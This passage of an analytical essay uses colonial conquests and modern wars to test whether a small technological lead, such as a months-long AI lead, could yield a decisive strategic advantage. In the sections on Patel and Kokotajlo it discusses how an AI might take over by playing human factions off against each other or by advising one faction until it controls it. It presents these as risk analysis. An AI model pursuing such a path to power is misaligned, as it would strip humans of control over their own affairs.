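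The Company could also promise its soldiers support years into the future. By the early nineteenth century soldiers in Madras could retire on half pay after 22 years, and the Bengal army settled retired and disabled men on land. Roy found no record of a pension scheme in any Indian army. Haidar Ali of Mysore paid his cavalry fixed wages, but when money ran short he cut the number of paid days and left the men to make up the difference by plunder. The Marathas came to rely on the Pindaris, irregular horsemen who were good at raids and at chasing a beaten enemy. Because they owned their mounts and got no compensation for losing them, they had strong reason to avoid fighting a disciplined army.

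Cooper sees the wars as a struggle over this market, an "all-India military bazaar" where the Company and the Marathas bid for mercenaries, muskets, cannon, horses and elephants. The Maratha armies included Hindus of every caste, Muslims, Sikhs and Christians, and many of these professionals could have served either side. Cooper argues that Indian soldiers were already disciplined, and that European drill made them interchangeable with European troops, so a commander could put a battalion of sepoys next to a British regiment and use both in the same way. Drill presumably also helped officers and gunners change employers.

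In this account, the Company won India when it could outbid everyone else in that market and leave its rivals short. In 1803 it did this directly by luring officers away from Sindia's brigades. Cooper thinks that espionage, bribery and arranged defections decided that year's war, and that economics and intelligence mattered more than drill or technology.

The missing officers are good evidence for Cooper's view, but Wellesley's troops still had to beat the Maratha infantry and guns at Assaye, where they suffered heavy casualties. Bribes weakened Sindia's army before the battle, but a less disciplined force than Wellesley's might still have lost to it.

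### Borrowing and shipping

Even with Bengal's taxes, the Company could not pay for its wars out of income. Its interest-bearing debt rose from 120 per cent of its yearly revenue in 1793 to more than 300 per cent in 1809. By Roy's figures, the Company raised about 90 per cent of its war finance in India, and London's share grew only after the wars of conquest were over. The Company was therefore borrowing in the same market as its enemies, and the figures don't support the common assumption that it had the advantage of cheap money from London, where interest was about 5 per cent, half the Indian rate.

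The difference was that the Company could carry more debt than the Marathas. Debt payments took about a third of the Peshwa's net income in the 1760s. The Company's fell from nearly 20 per cent of revenue to 12 per cent in the decade of its last Maratha war, which ended in 1818. In their last two wars against the Company, the Marathas raised money by mortgaging their right to make land grants, which left them with less to offer lenders the next time they needed to borrow.

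Many Indian lenders also preferred the Company. According to the Lowy Institute, Dalrymple argues that the Company lived off Indian financiers from 1780 because they expected to do better under it than under its rivals. A review of a later book by Roy, in the Indian magazine Open, describes merchants moving to Calcutta, Bombay and Madras to escape wars and Maratha raids, and bankers in Benares who feared the collapse of the state more than British rule. But in his 2010 paper Roy warns against treating the bankers' support as the cause of the Company's success. Indian rulers depended on bankers just as heavily, relations between the Company and the merchants were often distrustful, and bankers tend to back a government that already looks solvent.

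The Company's ships also made it more secure. The Nawab could take Calcutta in 1756, but he could not follow the Company to Madras. The Company could lose badly inland and still have its ports, while an Indian ruler who lost a war usually lost land and its taxes. In 1803 merchants shipped rice from Bengal to Bombay for the troops, and craftsmen there built gun carriages at short notice. Control of Bengal also gave the Company's army a near monopoly on saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder. The Marathas relied on bullock trains, which became easier to intercept as the Marathas lost territory, and their troops went into battle starving several times.

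Ocean-going warships were a technology, though critics of the technological explanation often list sea power among the non-technological causes. No Indian state ever built a fleet that could threaten the Company's, so a defender of the argument can fairly say that this gap helped the Company win. But the gap was very large and lasted for the whole conquest, so it is poor evidence for what small gaps can do.

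### Why Indian states did not combine

Military strength can be dangerous because it gives rivals a reason to unite. Oak and Swamy (2009), in *Commitment and Conquest*, therefore call the Company's strength "a mixed blessing" and ask why its rivals did not form lasting coalitions against it.

The usual answer is that Indian rulers were short-sighted and distrusted one another. The distrust is well documented. In 1783 the French general Bussy wondered whether France could unite the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore against the British. But, as Rajmohan Gandhi recounts in *Modern South India*, the Nizam (ruler) of Hyderabad had been urging the Mughal emperor not to recognise Tipu as ruler of Mysore.

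In *Myopia or strategic behavior?* (2012), Oak and Swamy argue that the rulers trusted the Company more than they trusted each other, and had reasons to. They studied the negotiations before the Third Mysore War of 1790–92, in which Hyderabad and the Marathas joined the Company against Tipu. Pitt's India Act of 1784 had limited the Company's freedom to start wars. When the Marathas proposed a defensive alliance against Tipu in 1787, the Governor-General, Lord Cornwallis, declined because the Act did not allow one until Tipu broke his agreements. Tipu attacked one of the Company's allies two years later, and the alliance went ahead.

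Suppose a Maratha minister in 1790 has to choose between helping the Company against Tipu and helping Tipu against the Company. Whichever partner he helps will be stronger afterwards and could turn on him. Tipu can promise not to, but nothing forces him to keep his promise. The Company has a law behind its promise and has just refused a tempting alliance because of that law. Choosing the Company is sensible even if the minister knows it is dangerous.

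This explains one war well, but the Marathas' protection did not last long. In 1802 the Peshwa, Baji Rao II, whom a rival Maratha chief had driven from his capital, signed the Treaty of Bassein and accepted Company troops for protection. Cooper thinks Baji Rao hoped to use the British for a while and then get rid of them. Governor-General Richard Wellesley, Arthur's brother, could now present a war on the other Maratha chiefs as the lawful defence of an ally. So the law that had made the Company's promises believable in 1790 did not stop it from fighting its former allies in 1803. Oak and Swamy also claimed less in the 2010 version of their first paper, which accepts military strength and mutual distrust as correct but incomplete explanations.

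Indian rulers sometimes united against the Company. In February 1764, after the Company had spent years defeating them separately, Mir Qasim, the emperor and the ruler of Awadh met and agreed to fight together, according to the podcast Travels Through Time, which draws on Dalrymple. Their combined army lost at Buxar that October. In 1780 the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad were in a coalition against the Company, which survived by settling with them one at a time. Unity would have made the conquest much harder, but it was not enough to beat drilled infantry at Buxar.

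### Making allies pay

The Company's alliances weakened its allies as well as its enemies. Under a subsidiary alliance, an Indian ruler accepted and paid for a force of Company troops to defend him. This appealed to rulers with hostile neighbours or ambitious relatives. But the payments left the ruler less money for his own army, so he needed the Company's troops more each year. The treaty also usually limited his dealings with other states.

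Awadh was the most extreme case. Between 1786 and 1792 its yearly payments to the Company for defence came to about 74 per cent of its revenue. The payments funded much of an army that Awadh could not command, stationed in both Awadh and Company territory. Roy describes Awadh as bankrupt, militarily dependent and losing control of its tax collectors, partly because of a crisis that the English had created. In 1801 the Company took about half of Awadh's territory in place of the payments.

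The French used the idea before the British, stationing troops under Bussy at the Nizam's court in Hyderabad in the 1750s. The troops cost the French company a great deal, as EBSCO notes, so Bussy persuaded the Nizam to lease it the Northern Circars, a stretch of the east coast, to cover the expense.

### The French comparison

The French company is the best test of how much weapons explain. It had much the same weapons and drill as the British company, and it won at Adyar before the British won any comparable victory. Under its governor-general, Joseph-François Dupleix, it put its own candidates on thrones in southern India, but by 1761 it had lost nearly everything.

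Dupleix overreached at Trichinopoly, a southern fortress town where a rival claimant held out with British backing, and the French company recalled him in 1754. EBSCO's *Carnatic Wars* dates British superiority over the French in India to these wars of 1746–54. The gap in resources then grew. After Plassey, Clive could send troops from Bengal to take the Northern Circars, whose revenue had supported Bussy's army. British warships helped cut off Pondicherry, the French capital in India, which surrendered in January 1761.

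Weapons therefore cannot explain why the British company beat the French one. Money, ships, the early capture of Bengal and some luck in generals are better candidates. But weapons may still have mattered to the conquest as a whole, and European drill may explain why any European company could build an empire in India. Two companies of foreign merchants, each with a few thousand soldiers, were competing to choose the rulers of southern India, which would have been hard to imagine if they had fought using armies like those of 1700.

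### Money without drill, and drill without money

Money alone did not make an Indian state strong. Judged by wealth, Bengal should have been the strongest state in India before the British arrived. It had a revenue of well over £2 million, but it ended up paying tribute to the Marathas to stop their raids. Awadh was also rich, and it paid the Company. A wealthy state without a good army tended to become a source of income for a state that had one.

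An army could be effective in India without European drill. Cooper estimates that the Marathas controlled about three-quarters of the subcontinent by the second quarter of the eighteenth century, and they gained that control largely with light cavalry. So the technology of the 1740s was not necessary for conquest in India, though it probably was for the Company, which had too few men to win any other way. If the Company had lost at Buxar, the emperor would have had no reason to grant it the taxes of Bengal the following year.

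Mysore, Sindia and the French company all fielded drilled infantry with modern guns, but they lacked the East India Company's money, and all of them lost. The Company lost battles too, at Wadgaon and Pollilur, but it could raise another army and come back. Tipu lost half his territory in 1792, and his next defeat ended his kingdom. By the 1790s Bengal's revenue had given the Company the ability to survive defeats, which was more useful than a better musket.

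The defender of the first premise is largely right that the early military gap brought in this revenue. But the gap produced an empire only because Panipat had removed the Company's competitors in the north, a banking family and a general wanted a new Nawab, and the province at stake happened to be the richest in India. After 1765 the Company still had to more than double what it collected, which it did through courts and auctions. The early advantage in drill was close to indispensable but far from sufficient, because it made the Company's money and allies more effective and would have achieved very little without them.

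### A conquest that took ninety years

The conquest of India can be dated from the Company's victory at Plassey in 1757 to its annexation of the Punjab in 1849. Cooper describes a process of more than two centuries, starting with the Company's founding in 1600. Thompson, in *The Making of the Indian Princes*, thinks India's political map was settled in the twenty years between Tipu's death in 1799 and the removal of the last Peshwa in 1819. Even by Thompson's dating, that came more than forty years after Plassey.

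It is therefore hard to say that the Company started with a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. An actor with such an advantage could have taken the rest of India from any coalition of rulers, but in 1780 a coalition came close to driving the Company back to its ports. In 1765 the Company had a modest lead, and it used the money from that lead to gain the next one. Its opponents had decades to respond and copied its infantry and artillery, but most did not manage to copy its finances.

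The slow pace of the conquest partly weakens the comparison with AI. If a small lead takes half a century to become dominance, a rival has time to catch up, make alliances or strike back, and a few months' delay at the start would hardly decide the outcome. But the slow pace also strengthens the comparison, because it shows that a lead can be dangerous long before it is decisive if it brings in the resources to extend itself. Someone who looked for a decisive advantage in 1757 would have found none and might have concluded that there was nothing to fear.

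### Patel's version of the analogy

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has drawn a different lesson about AI from the same history. He did so in *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy*, a conversation with the economics writer Noah Smith and the host Erik Torenberg that the venture capital firm a16z posted on 4 August 2025. The remark comes about an hour and seven minutes into the video, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*.

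Patel said he worried less about people playing AIs off against each other than about "the AI playing us off each other", as the East India Company had done with India's provinces until people realised it controlled the country. He then cited the Spanish conquerors, a few hundred of whom took over an empire of ten million.

In the argument against slowing down, the Company stands for a country with better AI and the Indian states stand for its rivals. In Patel's version, the Company stands for the AI itself and the Indian states for all the human factions. Musket drill hardly matters here, because he fears that each faction will find the AI a more useful ally than the other factions. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on LessWrong, similarly describes how the Company began with narrow commercial aims and ended up running a state through alliances, subsidies and tax rights. It warns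 that AI systems that manage logistics or finance could gain power in the same gradual way.

The history supports Patel's reading better than the one about weapons. Rulers in Awadh and Pune accepted Company troops because they feared a neighbour more, and by the time they feared the Company most, they could no longer do without it. A government that relies increasingly on AI for its defence because its rival is doing the same would be in a similar position. The analogy is weaker on coordination. The Company was a single organisation with directors, a treasury and a chain of command, so it could carry out one policy across many alliances. Indian history provides no evidence on whether AIs built by competing companies would act together in that way.

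## Other gaps, with and without conquest

The first premise is a general claim about what small gaps can do, and India is only one case. A fair test needs other encounters between unequal sides, including some in which the stronger side gained little. The relevant facts about each are how large the gap was, how long the leader had before the other side could respond, how united the other side was, and what the leader gained.

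### The conquistadors

Patel's second example, the Spanish conquests in the Americas, is also the subject of the essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher then writing for AI Impacts. He argued that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better" than its opponents'.

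Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took the emperor hostage in the Aztec capital and had to fight his way out of the city in 1520. The next year he came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors, and won. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and ruled through puppet emperors, though the Spanish needed another forty years to end the resistance. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to control Indian Ocean trade by capturing its main ports, and had largely done so by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

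Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains this. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and sailed home, they would not have taken Mexico. He guesses that the missing factor was experience, because the Spanish and Portuguese had practised this kind of conquest elsewhere and their victims had never faced it. In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle.

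Matthew Barnett, replying to the essay, objected that Old World diseases were the main reason Europeans could conquer the Americas. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir, and the war over the succession was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Barnett added that Europeans couldn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans were not dying of European diseases, even though many African states had no better technology than the Incas.

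Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso. He also argued that the Aztecs and Incas would still have outnumbered the Spaniards by roughly a thousand to one after losing nine-tenths of their people. Barnett replied that a society that loses so many people also loses its chain of command, so a count of the survivors overstates its strength. For a while Kokotajlo qualified his conclusion with the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories.

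He may have been too quick to withdraw it. The timing in Mexico supports him, because Cortés had captured the emperor and won over Tlaxcala, the Aztecs' enemy, before smallpox arrived. In Peru, though, the epidemic and the civil war came before the conquest. Afonso is a weak substitute because he took ports rather than empires, and Portuguese warships were better than almost any others in the Indian Ocean.

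The other objection is that Cortés relied on native allies, who made up about 98 per cent of his army by Kokotajlo's estimate. One could fairly describe the fall of the Aztecs as a revolt by their neighbours and subjects, after which the Spaniards betrayed their partners and kept the empire. Kokotajlo accepts this and sees it as how the conquest worked, much as historians of India see the East India Company's alliances.

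The gap in the Americas also probably wasn't small. The Spaniards had horses, steel and dense, disciplined infantry. These were old technologies in Europe and Asia, and a Roman army would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. The Spaniards' advantage was limited, since many of them gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour and Cortés came close to losing everyone several times. But the gap was far wider than at Buxar or Assaye.

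The essay also answers a different question from whether to slow down. Kokotajlo was arguing against the view that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He concluded that a small AI might manage it in mildly favourable circumstances, for example by advising one human faction until the AI was in charge. Cortés, who had few resources and was defying his own superiors, is a good analogy for such an AI but a poor one for a country several months ahead of another. The United States and China are already the two strongest powers and have studied each other for decades, whereas the Aztec emperor did not know what the Spaniards were or how many might follow. A comment on LessWrong, *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, points out that even with centuries of hindsight it is very hard to say what the emperor should have done.

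### China, Ethiopia and Japan

Britain's advantage over China in the Opium War of 1839–42 was much wider than its advantage over any Indian army of the 1790s. The British had steamships that could travel upriver against wind and tide. China's Qing dynasty had sailing junks, matchlocks and many cannon of seventeenth-century design. In January 1841 a British squadron captured the forts guarding the approach to Canton and destroyed a Chinese fleet within a few hours. Fewer than a hundred British soldiers and sailors died in combat in the war, though disease killed many more.

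Britain got Hong Kong, access to five ports and a large indemnity, but it did not take over China. A second war, which ended in 1860 with British and French troops in Beijing, brought further concessions, but the Qing stayed on the throne until 1912. They could not catch up quickly, and a huge civil war broke out in 1850, so Britain had both the time and the openings that the Company had enjoyed in India. But Britain wanted trade, and a weak government that honoured its treaties was cheaper than an empire of some 400 million people. Britain even helped the dynasty put down the rebels. This is not very comforting for an opponent of slowing down, because a rival that could dictate treaties for decades would be bad enough, even though that is far short of complete domination.

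Italy had a much smaller advantage over Ethiopia, and it lost. The Italian text of their 1889 treaty made Ethiopia a protectorate, but the Amharic text did not. The emperor, Menelik II, rejected the Italian version and spent the next few years buying modern rifles from France, Russia and Italy itself. On 1 March 1896 about 17,000 troops under Italian command advanced on his army near Adwa. They had a bad map, and their columns lost touch in the night. Menelik had perhaps 100,000 men, most with rifles, and his army defeated the columns one at a time.

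The Italians had hoped that the regional lords, especially in the northern province of Tigray, would desert Menelik. Instead, nearly all of them marched with him, and two who had backed Italy changed sides shortly before the battle. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

In the 1890s Ethiopia could match Italy by buying rifles, but it had no industry that could keep up with the next change in technology. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and took the capital within eight months. British and Ethiopian troops drove the Italians out in 1941.

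Japan built its own arms industry. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and Western powers imposed treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted their citizens from its courts. When the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū resisted, foreign fleets bombarded them in 1863 and 1864. Both domains then bought Western arms, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogun, Japan's military ruler. The new government brought in conscription, built arsenals and shipyards, hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

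The Western powers therefore had about half a century in which they were far stronger than Japan, and none of them conquered it. They watched one another closely, and Japan had little that was easy to seize. The Japanese also gave them few openings. The civil war of 1868–69 lasted less than a year and a half, and neither side invited in a foreign army.

Japan's approach seems to have been the only one that worked for long. In a 2026 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, the historian Tonio Andrade said that by the late nineteenth century a country could not catch up by importing weapons, because it needed the machine shops, institutions and science behind them.

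### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This was as wide a gap in type of weapon as any in history, and the United States had four years to exploit it. In that time the Soviet Union installed communist governments across eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and Mao Zedong's communists won most of China. President Truman responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal. He also sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

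The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked because the United States had very few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and crews would have had to assemble each one before using it. In 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but not to make the Soviet government surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

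American leaders also had little wish to attempt conquest. Voters wanted the soldiers home, and in 1946 the government proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms the Soviet Union refused. Some, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought the West should threaten war to force Soviet agreement, but the American government made no such threat.

How much the case proves depends on which of these reasons mattered more. If the United States could have dominated the Soviet Union but chose not to, a defender of the third premise can say that a more ruthless government would have chosen differently. The Harmon report suggests that even a ruthless government would have faced a long and costly war. The American arsenal grew enormous only in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had bombs too. Inventing the bomb first was not enough, because the United States also needed time to build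 many bombs before the Soviet Union had any.

In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in 1953. The Soviet Union tested one within weeks, using a design that spies had stolen from the American programme.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear case. He recommends that democracies use a lead in AI as the United States used its nuclear lead, by offering help with peaceful uses in exchange for a nonproliferation regime backed by American power. He calls this the only path "that's been shown to work". But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, nineteen years after the American nuclear monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union helped draft it. The treaty shows what two rivals with similar weapons could agree on at least as much as it shows the value of being ahead.

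### The Gulf War

The 1991 war against Iraq is better evidence for what technology can do. Aschenbrenner describes the coalition as 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. He notes that the Iraqis had had ample time to dig in, and that the coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, though attackers normally want three to five times as many men as the defenders. He attributes the coalition's victory to its technology.

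Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, disagreed. Stephen Biddle, a defence analyst, wanted to explain why the coalition had fewer than one death for every 3,000 soldiers. That was less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, another famously one-sided victory. He argued that better weapons can't be the whole explanation, because coalition units with old weapons did just as well. The US Marines mostly had tanks from the 1960s without thermal sights, which detect heat and so work in darkness and dust, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army. And at an American training centre in the Mojave Desert, a highly skilled mock enemy with simulated Soviet tanks almost always beat American units that had the newest tanks.

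Biddle estimated that at least 600 Iraqi tanks actively resisted, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. But their crews fought badly. The elite Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop a shell, and they showed the Americans where to aim. Its outposts also failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming. At the battle of 73 Easting, many Iraqi crews thought the first explosions were an air raid and ran for the shelters, leaving their tanks empty. Nine American tanks and twelve lighter vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles there in about forty minutes.

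To separate the causes, Biddle used a computer simulation of this battle and changed one or two things at a time.

| Change to the simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but stay behind sand piles | about 2 |
| Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
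| Americans lack thermal sights, and Iraqis get a warning | 39 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

When both Iraqi errors were corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles and destroyed only about 30 Iraqi ones, instead of 86. Correcting only one error barely helped the Iraqis, because advanced weapons could exploit either error alone. When the Americans had less advanced weapons, the same errors did the Iraqis much less harm. Biddle concluded that new technology makes mistakes more damaging than before but changes little between equally skilled armies.

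In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle answered several critics. Daryl Press thought that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough by itself. Thomas Keaney stressed air power, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought the coalition won because it had a better picture of the battlefield. Biddle replied that Press had explained the one-sided victory, which was no surprise, but not the surprisingly low losses, which were ten times lower than in any comparable war. He also disputed that American tanks were nearly invulnerable, since poorly skilled Iraqi gunners had destroyed four in one battle.

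Biddle's distinction between winning and winning with few losses matters for AI because a decisive strategic advantage requires the leader to win without ruinous losses. His simulations suggest that even a generation's lead in technology does not guarantee low losses against a competent army. But they come from a single battle, and the simulated Iraqis with the two errors corrected also matched American skill in everything else, as Biddle stressed. Few armies are that good, so Aschenbrenner's reading holds up fairly well for wars against ordinary opponents.

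The victory also raised expectations that it could not meet. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* recalls that the first President Bush and his national security adviser wrote of keeping "the strings of control tightly" in American hands. By displaying its lead, the United States showed China, a future rival, what to work on. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese officers who studied the war concluded mainly that they needed to conduct joint operations and master new technology, and paid less attention to the gap in skill.

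### Historians on Europe's lead

Historians have argued for decades over whether gaps like these explain European expansion as a whole. In *The Military Revolution* (1988), Geoffrey Parker argued that they do. The Mershon Center's *Revising 'The Military Revolution'* lists his causes as the mass production of bronze cannon in the late fifteenth century, ships that could cross oceans and carry such guns, fortresses that could withstand cannon, and drilled infantry. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How the Western military dynamo developed*, European powers controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914, and Parker set out to explain how they reached the first 35 per cent. In *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (2022), Parker keeps almost all of his original claims but now describes bursts of rapid change within a longer evolution.

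Parker's account leaves open why Europeans pulled ahead with a technology that came from China. Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, an economic historian's answer, models war as a tournament. Two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*. Each buys military effort, at a cost of *c₁* or *c₂* per unit, and pays a fixed sum *b* to go to war at all. A ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total effort. If both choose their best response to the other, the first ruler expects to gain

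*P* × (*c₂* / (*c₁* + *c₂*))² − *b*.

Suppose the prize is worth 100. If effort costs both rulers the same, each expects 25 before paying the fixed cost *b*. If it costs the first ruler three times as much, he expects only 6.25. When *b* is 10, the evenly matched rulers fight, but the weaker ruler in the lopsided pair does not. Hoffman adds that rulers learn by fighting, so gunpowder weapons improve fastest where closely matched rivals spend heavily on them year after year, as they did in western Europe. China was usually far more powerful than its neighbours. According to a review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, China taxed lightly and spent mainly on defence against nomads, which left little for its navy.

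Andrade agrees that competition drives military technology but denies that only Europe had such competition. He told ChinaTalk that China was often several warring states, and that its weapons advanced in those periods. The Ming dynasty copied Portuguese cannon quickly. The Qing fell behind later, when they had few serious rivals and cared more about the stability of their rule. Andrade also said that the only real way to measure military effectiveness is to watch two sides fight. If so, outsiders can miss a dangerous gap, as defenders of the first premise think, but a leader can't be sure of its own lead either.

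J. C. Sharman rejects Parker's thesis for the period before industrialisation. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he argues that European expeditions abroad lacked the innovations that supposedly defined the revolution in Europe, and that Europeans expanded because they found local allies and, above all, deferred to powerful states such as the Mughal and Ming empires. He extends the argument in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). According to StrategyPage's summary, Europeans in those centuries built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. Peter Gordon's review of the book also reports a contrast between Asian land empires that lasted for centuries and European maritime ones that lasted for decades.

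Sharman's view fits the Portuguese in Asia and the Company before 1757 very well. It probably understates the value of ships, and it explains less about the Company's conquests after it won Bengal. The dispute is also mostly about the years before 1800. Europe's share of the world's land more than doubled over the next century, when Europe had steamships, railways and eventually machine guns, and the technological gap was no longer small.

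### Which cases people remember

The first premise is that a small gap can be enough for conquest. To judge how often it is enough, we would need to know how many small gaps there have been. Suppose one side had slightly better weapons in a hundred encounters, and five ended in conquest and the rest in a treaty, a skirmish or nothing much. Books about empire would cover the five conquests. A reader would correctly learn that conquerors often had only a slight edge, but might wrongly infer that a slight edge often leads to conquest.

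Kokotajlo saw this problem and denied that he had "cherry-picked" his cases. He argued that three huge successes within a few decades, all by people from one small region, were too many to be luck, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. When a listener at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar.

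Attempts at conquest failed in other ways too. Hernando de Soto led more than 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539, fought many battles, and died there in 1542 without conquering anything. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for three more centuries. Afonso failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513, and the Ming navy beat the Portuguese off the Chinese coast in the 1520s. Even the East India Company fought the Mughals in the 1680s, lost, and had to pay a fine and beg for pardon. Kokotajlo claimed only that such conquests happen occasionally, so these cases don't refute him, but they weaken any argument that needs such conquests to be likely.

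Scholars show this bias too. In *The Power of Gunpowder* (Caltech Magazine, 2016), Hoffman named China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire as really the only places that had escaped conquest by 1914, but Ethiopia and Siam had escaped too. Adding famous exceptions does not remove the bias, because people remember Adwa for being unusual. Nobody has a complete list of encounters, so the cases are much better evidence of which conditions went with conquest than of how probable conquest is.

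### Conditions that recur

| Case | Gap | Time the leader had | The other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Peru, 1519–72 | Wide: steel, horses, ships | Decades | Divided; epidemics | Conquest |
| Indian Ocean ports, 1506–13 | Small on land, wide at sea | Decades at sea | Divided | Control of ports |
| China, 1839–60 | Wide: industrial | Decades | One state, then civil war | Imposed treaties |
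| Ethiopia, 1896 | Small | A few years | United | Defeat for Italy |
| Japan, 1853–1905 | Wide, then closed | About 50 years | Mostly united | Imposed treaties, later revised |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | One decisive weapon, few copies | 4 years | United | No conquest |
| Iraq, 1991 | 20 to 30 years | Not closed | Isolated | Iraqi army beaten, government survived |

The successful conquerors nearly always got most of their soldiers from the society they were conquering. Tlaxcala gave Cortés his army, Inca nobles fought for Pizarro, and the East India Company relied on sepoys. Where local rulers refused to deal with the invader, as in Ethiopia, or settled their quarrels themselves, as in Japan, foreign powers gained much less, even with a large technological lead.

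The conquerors' early successes also gave them resources for further conquest. Cortés gained allies with every victory, and the Company gained Bengal's taxes. An atomic attack on Soviet cities would have left the United States with ruins to occupy and no more soldiers than before.

The conquerors' opponents rarely had time to learn. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor at their first meeting. But Japan had fifteen years between the arrival of the American ships and the change of government, and Menelik had nearly seven between the disputed treaty and Adwa. The conquerors' own countries were also safe, whereas a war with the Soviet Union would have put America's allies at risk within days.

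Finally, the gaps that led to conquest were many years long, even when they looked small on the battlefield. Indian armies needed decades to match the Company's infantry, and Aschenbrenner's own best example is a lead of 20 to 30 years. No lead of a few months has clearly brought lasting dominance. But before AI, few technologies changed enough in a few months for such a lead to matter much.

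## How a few months' lead in AI could amount to decades

The second premise is that a lead of months in AI could match the technological gaps that led to conquest, which took decades to close. That would require AI to speed up technology enormously and the leader to stay months ahead during that speedup, which is the harder condition to meet.

### Thirty years divided by the speed of progress

Kokotajlo set out the argument in detail in 2019, starting from a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". People who agreed with Christiano often found this reassuring because they expected many companies and countries to make progress together, with no single project able to out-invent all the others combined. Kokotajlo accepted the prediction but still saw a chance of 30 per cent or more that one project would be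 able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He compared the military strength of countries using Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare theirs. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the formula gives the stronger player an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player rated 400 points above an opponent has a 10/11 chance of winning, or about nine in ten. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. For the second comparison, he asked readers to imagine the whole country travelling back in time and going to war.

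He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He wrote that in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer ones would be limited only by their supply of ammunition. Great powers never had such a lead over one another, so they kept each other in check.

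The figure of 30 years is rough, and Kokotajlo said he was no historian. A Germany transported to 1910 would have lost its foreign suppliers, and the refineries and steelworks of the time could not have kept its tanks running for long. The figure must also depend on the leader's size, because a lead that made a great power unbeatable would not make Luxembourg unbeatable. But the figure is not absurd, since the coalition that crushed the Iraqi army in 1991 was 20 to 30 years ahead.

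If a 30-year lead was enough at the old pace, and AI makes progress *s* times faster, a lead of 30/*s* years would be enough. At *s* = 10 that is 3 years, and at *s* = 100 it is 0.3 years, or a little under four months. This assumes that only the amount of progress matters. Some things might take as long as ever, such as training officers, and the time that took held back the Indian armies of the eighteenth century.

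Kokotajlo then used a simple model to explain how one project could get that far ahead. In the model, many projects discover innovations, and each either publishes what it finds or keeps it secret. Every project can use all the published innovations plus its own secrets. Suppose that 90 innovations are public, the leading project has 10 secret ones and its closest rival has 5. The leader can use 100 innovations and the rival 95. The other projects together may have far more secrets than the leader, but no single one of them can use them all. So the leader only needs more secrets than any one competitor, and if projects with more innovations also discover new ones faster, its lead grows.

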